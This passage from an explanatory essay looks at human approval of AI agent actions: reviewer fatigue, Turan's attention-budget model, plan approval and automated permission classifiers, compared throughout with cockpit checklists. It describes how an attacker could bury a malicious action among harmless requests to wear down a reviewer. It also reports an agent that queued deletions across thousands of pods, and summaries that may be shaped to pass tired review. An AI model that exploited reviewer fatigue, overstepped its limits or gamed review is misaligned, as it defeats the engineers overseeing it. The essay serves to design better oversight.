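The renewal covers four hours of work at once. Many agents instead ask before each change, and a server agent that did so might make 200 requests in a session. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Suppose that the rate is exactly 17% for the first 50 requests and 5% for the rest, and that one dangerous request is equally likely to be anywhere among the 200. The engineer will catch it

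(50 × 17% + 150 × 5%) ÷ 200 = 8% of the time.

Now suppose a filter sends the engineer only ten requests and approves the rest. Even if the dangerous one is always among the ten, the engineer will catch it only 17% of the time. If the filter approves the dangerous request half the time, the catch rate falls to 8.5%, and the company has gained almost nothing.

This calculation is only an illustration. Nobody has shown that attention drops in a single step at the fiftieth prompt, and the testers' rates may not hold for engineers looking after their own servers. Engineers who received ten requests might also read each one more carefully than the testers read their first 50.

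Fewer requests give the engineer more time for each one, which helps if the company uses that time for a better check. Spending ten seconds on each of 200 requests takes about 33 minutes. With only ten requests, the same 33 minutes would allow more than three minutes for each, enough to check the storage screen or ask a colleague.

Yan's experiment shows what can happen otherwise. People who set standing rules in advance received 10.9 prompts on average, compared with 18 for those who had to approve every action. But the share of the agent's overstepping actions that they blocked was 20 percentage points lower. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 overstepping actions that went ahead under their rules. They also did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing the rules.

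### Attention as a budget

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, published in June, works out what follows if every request uses up some of a reviewer's attention. The model has three parts:

1. An AI model gives each of 125 agent actions a risk score. Turan labeled 42 of them safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block, and counts the last two groups as dangerous.
2. The system sends every action above a chosen score to the reviewer and lets the others run.
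3. The reviewer is perfect for the first *C* requests. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each request, down to a minimum of 20%.

If the system sends too few requests, dangerous actions run without review. If it sends too many, the reviewer tires and approves them. Turan calculated the best balance for three values of *C*:

| Requests before the reviewer tires | Best share to send | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything goes to the reviewer |
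|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, asking about every action is less safe than asking about roughly two-thirds of them. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from assuming that reviewers tire, and did not test it on people. The percentages also depend on an unusual mix of actions, two-thirds of which count as dangerous. The best share to ask about would probably be very different for an agent whose requests are nearly all harmless. Reviewers in the model also start out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early on.

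The model is more useful for showing how somebody could exploit a tired reviewer. Suppose an attacker who controls the agent hides one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. With *C* at 25 and a system that sends 88% of routine actions for review, the attack succeeds 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. If the system sends 26%, the attack doesn't begin to succeed until after about 100. In the server example, a burst of trivial requests shortly before a deletion would be a reason to stop the agent.

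Reid and colleagues recommend limiting how much each reviewer handles in a given period. When requests exceed that limit, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Airline crews have no such limit on their checklists, but each card has a fixed number of items, whereas an agent can generate any number of requests.

### Reviewing plans and choosing reviewers

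Approving a plan once is another way to save attention. Anthropic introduced Claude Code's plan mode partly because users sometimes tune out repeated prompts. The server agent could submit its plan for the next four hours, and the engineer would approve, change or reject it as a whole. This gives the engineer something to decide, but the plan is only a prediction of what the agent will do. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to its actions. The engineer would still need the do-verify check four hours later.

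Users can also approve a plan by accident. In Claude Code, pressing Shift+Tab switches between modes, including out of plan mode. According to Anthropic's documentation, the same keys approve the plan if the approval prompt is open. Boeing's horn created a similar risk because it also had two meanings.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose that the overseer should not benefit from the approval, which rules out an engineer whose project is waiting for the agent. They recommend that managers drop targets that reward volume, and that reviewers take breaks, share long tasks in shifts, and rotate between work with and without AI. They collected these measures from research on automation and human attention and added some of their own, but did not test them on people supervising agents.

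Cockpit evidence on rotating partners is mixed. Pilots who regularly fly together, like the two at Bedford, may stop questioning a shared shortcut, but new partners may make more slips. The company could rotate engineers among several agents often enough that each sometimes reviews an agent that a colleague reviewed last, but not so often that they constantly face unfamiliar servers.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for signs of failing attention, such as review times that shrink while approvals stay constant. Another of their suggestions is to plant known errors, as airports do with fake weapons. An engineer who misses one could take a break or retrain. They warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers may use the data to judge performance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. An engineer who knows that fast approvals look bad can wait before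 clicking.

### Leaving routine review to software

Some would remove people from most of these decisions. Anthropic argues that an automated reviewer already does better than a typical user clicking through prompts. In one case at the company, an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. The reviewer flagged the commands before they ran. Even a conscientious engineer might have missed them among hundreds of routine ones.

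The classifier also makes mistakes. Anthropic hired the safety company Apollo Research to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements. An earlier independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, used deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported at the time. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, such as the servers in the example.

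If software handled the routine requests, the engineer would make perhaps a few decisions a week, on requests that the software had flagged or the company had reserved for people. A much larger share of these would deserve a refusal, which should help the engineer catch them, because people find targets more reliably when targets are more common. Limiting the engineer's decisions also resembles Boeing's advice to keep the 757's checklist short.

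The drawback is that people lose practice. Mitchell and colleagues draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operators are to take over. An engineer who has not looked closely at the servers for months may not see why a proposed change is dangerous. Reid and colleagues recommend reserving some decisions for people, partly to maintain their skills. Airlines have the same problem with emergencies, so their pilots practice them in simulators.

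### Where the comparison fails

The planned flap setting is known before the crew reads the checklist, so everyone can agree afterwards whether the crew's answer was right. There may be no agreed right answer for an agent's plan. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions three times, in the roles of a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 of them safe and the cautious one 45. The three reviewers' agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some disagreement was inevitable because Turan had told them to differ, but engineers also differ in how much risk they accept. The cockpit formats fit the backup and the accounts much better than the proposal to move customer records abroad. For a decision like that, the company needs a discussion among people who know the business and the law, and a checklist can only make sure the discussion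 happens.

Cockpit instruments can fail, but nobody trains them on pilots' reactions. AI developers often train models on human feedback, and Mitchell and colleagues describe a loop that could result. Tired reviewers approve summaries that are confident and easy to skim. If developers count those approvals as success, training will favor such summaries, making careful review even less likely. Mitchell and colleagues did not measure this effect, but the hypothesis is a good reason to keep the agent's own report off the renewal screen until the engineer has checked the other sources.

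Pilots are on board the aircraft they check, so they have more reason to be careful than the engineer, who will go home safely even if the company loses its data. But personal danger did not prevent the lapses at Dallas or Bedford, and the driver at Port Hedland was also in danger, at the front of the train. We should not assume that heavier penalties for reviewers could make up for a poor format.

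The renewal deadline also creates pressure, because if the authorization lapses, the agent stops, and the company's website may soon stop too. Airline crews feel similar pressure when they risk losing a departure slot or, like the Pan American crew in Alaska, missing a controller's deadline. Salerno and colleagues suggest that repeated approvals of agents' requests may reflect fatigue and the pressure to deliver, not a real preference. An engineer who has a doubt about the backup and only two minutes left has a strong reason to renew first and check the backup afterwards.

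A crew that finds a problem before take-off can stay on the ground, where the aircraft is safe. The company has to create an equivalent safe state for its agent. When the authorization lapses, the servers could keep running while the agent loses only its ability to change or delete anything. The screen could open an hour before the deadline and offer a short extension with the same restrictions. Tonight's engineer could then refuse to renew, keep the website up and spend the rest of the shift finding out why the backup file is empty.
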